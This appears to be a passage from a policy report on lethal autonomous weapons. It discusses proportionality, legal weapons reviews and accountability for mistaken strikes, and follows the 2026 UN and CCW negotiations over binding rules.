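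Proportionality depends on the surroundings as well as the target. Two tanks can both score 0.98 even if one stands in an empty field and the other beside a clinic. The military value of destroying them can also differ, and can change during the flight. If several strikes have one goal, such as disabling an air-defence system by destroying its radars, the ICRC accepts that a commander may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack. Otherwise, he has to weigh each one separately. A commander who sends a drone to attack any truck in a district for six hours would have to weigh strikes on trucks he has never seen, in places he cannot predict.

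The duty to call off an attack is also hard to meet when nobody can reach the weapon. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed or independence doesn't excuse its user. If a feasible alternative would have let a person intervene, the attacker may have had to choose it. Armies can partly answer this by pointing to jamming, since a remotely controlled drone may not be a feasible alternative where its link would fail. But a drone that nobody can reach may search for hours, during which families can drive into the area. This weakens any comparison armies make with artillery shells, which can't be called back either but usually land within a minute or two.

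### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but recommends such legal reviews. Its *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020) advises governments to consult lawyers regularly during development, to check whether modifications raise legal problems, and to review new uses of an existing weapon if they differ significantly from those originally planned.

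Detectors complicate legal weapons reviews because their performance depends heavily on the setting. Lawyers might reasonably approve a vehicle detector for a desert without civilian traffic, but their approval would not extend to a town. The software can also change after the review. According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects. Retraining the network can do this, and so can lowering the confidence threshold from 0.99 to 0.80 without changing the drone or the network.

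A developer who retrained a network every week would need either weekly reviews or a rule about which changes are too small to need review. Governments have not agreed on such a rule. In September 2026, France and the United States listed the review of modified systems among the unresolved issues, according to a United Nations transcript.

Reviewers must also decide how well anyone needs to understand the weapon. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it does, and compares using one to firing blindly. According to the paper, users need to know, among other things, how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how weather or deception might cause errors. This is less demanding than tracing each score through millions of learned numbers, a standard every neural network would fail. A thoroughly tested detector could meet the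 paper's requirement in familiar conditions. A weapon that kept learning after launch probably could not, because the tests would have been done on an earlier version.

Blanchard and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would still have to specify how much unpredictability is too much. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might be acceptable under some conditions.

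Governments review their own weapons, and Article 36 does not require them to publish the results. The ICRC considers the reviews essential but not a substitute for international limits.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

A draft of the UN text stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a point that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. That principle rules out blaming the detector but doesn't identify the person who should answer for a wrong strike.

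Suppose a drone kills a farmer because its detector labelled his tractor "tank". If the commander knew that most of the traffic was civilian and that the detector wrongly flagged 2% of it, he had good reason to expect such a death and may be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. If he had received only a precision figure of 98% from a test range, and nobody had told him it would not apply on this road, much of the fault lies with the people who tested and approved the weapon. If the tests were sound, the error was extremely rare and everyone took all feasible precautions, the strike may have been a mistake that broke no law.

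Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, though some courts also accept recklessness. An officer who honestly trusted a misleading test result may have had none of these. The state can be responsible for a violation by its forces even if no individual committed a crime, so the farmer's family may still be able to pursue the matter if a prosecution fails. In practice, they would need to know which version of the network the drone carried, what the threshold was and who had set it.

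Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either, since the military's investigation of the 2018 pickup strike in Somalia found no one at fault. Autonomy may make such cases more common by spreading the choices among a developer, a tester, a lawyer and a commander, none of whom selected the target.

### The arguments over new rules

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians. The treaty would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require a supervisor who can stop them or, where necessary, a means of self-destruction.

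The case for these limits is strong because they are close to what careful armies already do. Most existing autonomous weapons attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, usually with an operator watching. The limits also restrict the weapon to targets whose legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. The ICRC also points to landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and again in 1996 before most decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Bans on some exploding bullets and on blinding lasers worked better because they came before armies had used the weapons in battle.

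The proposed treaty would forbid many attacks that can be lawful, which is its main drawback for armies. Soldiers on foot are lawful targets unless they are surrendering or defenceless, and so are civilian trucks while they carry troops. A ban on targeting people would also leave some people unprotected, since a weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews.

States that prefer to rely on existing law can answer that it already prohibits the worst attacks. It bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a military objective and any attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. A new ban would therefore mostly prevent otherwise lawful attacks, and it could stop armies from using software that identifies targets more accurately than people do. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that these weapons offered large humanitarian advantages.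 It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States is less dismissive of further rules. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), it argues that governments should both guard against the technology's risks and use it to improve compliance with international humanitarian law. In September 2026, its delegation asked for more work on how existing rules apply to these weapons, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

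Relying on existing law leaves each army to interpret important words such as "feasible" and "excessive". The ICRC points out that states already disagree about what IHL requires of autonomous weapons. Russia's claim of humanitarian advantages is hard to reconcile with its attacks on petrol stations. But those attacks do not show that a new treaty would help, because a government that disregards the present rules might refuse to sign the treaty or disregard it too.

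Some people would argue that a strict threshold protects civilians better than a soldier's guess. A frightened soldier may fire at a shape in the dark because waiting could get him killed. A drone's owners can accept its loss, so they can forbid any attack below a very high calibrated score. They can test this rule on thousands of images, apply it the same way every time, and record each detection for investigators. Misidentification has caused many civilian deaths, so a rule that reduced it could save lives.

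That argument is strongest for tanks and other distinctive military equipment, in conditions that the tests covered. It is much weaker for trucks and people, because a high score does not establish their legal status. It also gives at least as much support to requiring both a high score and a person's approval, so that the detector could block a strike but never trigger one on its own. This would keep much of the protection without removing human judgement, but it requires a working link and a person who does not simply trust the score.

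Ukraine also raises the argument of national survival. The sociologist of war Andrew Hoskins told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This explains why governments resist limits, but IHL binds defenders as well as aggressors and protects civilians whichever side is right. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages. Ukraine's trials in Crimea suggest that this rule allows exceptions or did not apply to them.

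### The text of September 2026

The UN expert group's report, adopted by consensus in September, gives governments a shared starting point. It describes the weapons in paragraph 25, affirms that IHL applies to them, requires "control and human judgment" for compliance with that law, and lists ways to reduce risk.

Delegations also argued about the order of those words. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected to the earlier phrase "human judgment and control" because it could suggest continuous control over the weapon. Singapore called such control impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The ICRC did not insist on it either, and its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. The practical dispute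 is therefore mostly about which limits people should set before launch and whether those limits are compulsory.

Türkiye put a narrow reading of the text on record before joining the consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. It has four main points:

- Where the text uses the word "must", it restates existing duties and binds each state only as far as that state's own obligations go.
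- Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and accepting the text does not mean accepting that these duties are settled customary law.
- The references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.
- A weapon may carry out autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorised earlier, including for self-protection and navigation.

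The strongest reason for such a statement is that governments should not acquire treaty duties by approving a technical report. Türkiye also opposes using the report as the basis for a binding treaty. In Türkiye's view, a commander who had set the labels, threshold, area and time might already have exercised the necessary control. The ICRC would also ask whether the commander could foresee and limit the effects. Türkiye and the ICRC could therefore accept the same sentence about human control and still disagree about whether a particular drone satisfies it.

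Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text in the final session. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, terms that would have given governments a clearer reason to demand error rates and records of detections. The chair's summary says that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which could support similar demands less directly. An earlier draft had limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for that limit to be restored and for a ban on targeting people, but the July draft included neither.

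### The November 2026 conference

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations.

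Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Under the compromise, quoted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), states have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group can recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews. The instrument could equally end up as voluntary guidelines.

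Opposition to binding rules extended beyond the three countries that Geo News names. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. It lists Ukraine and China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to support one. Diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks but described the Americans as looking for a compromise. The United States had suggested spending five years on the mandate, and an adviser at Human Rights Watch replied that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months.

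A month before the conference, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. They could try to write a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could veto it, as governments did for anti-personnel mines. India and South Africa have warned that separate talks could divide the rules. A separate treaty would also bind only the states that joined it, and the largest makers of autonomous weapons would probably stay out, at least at first.
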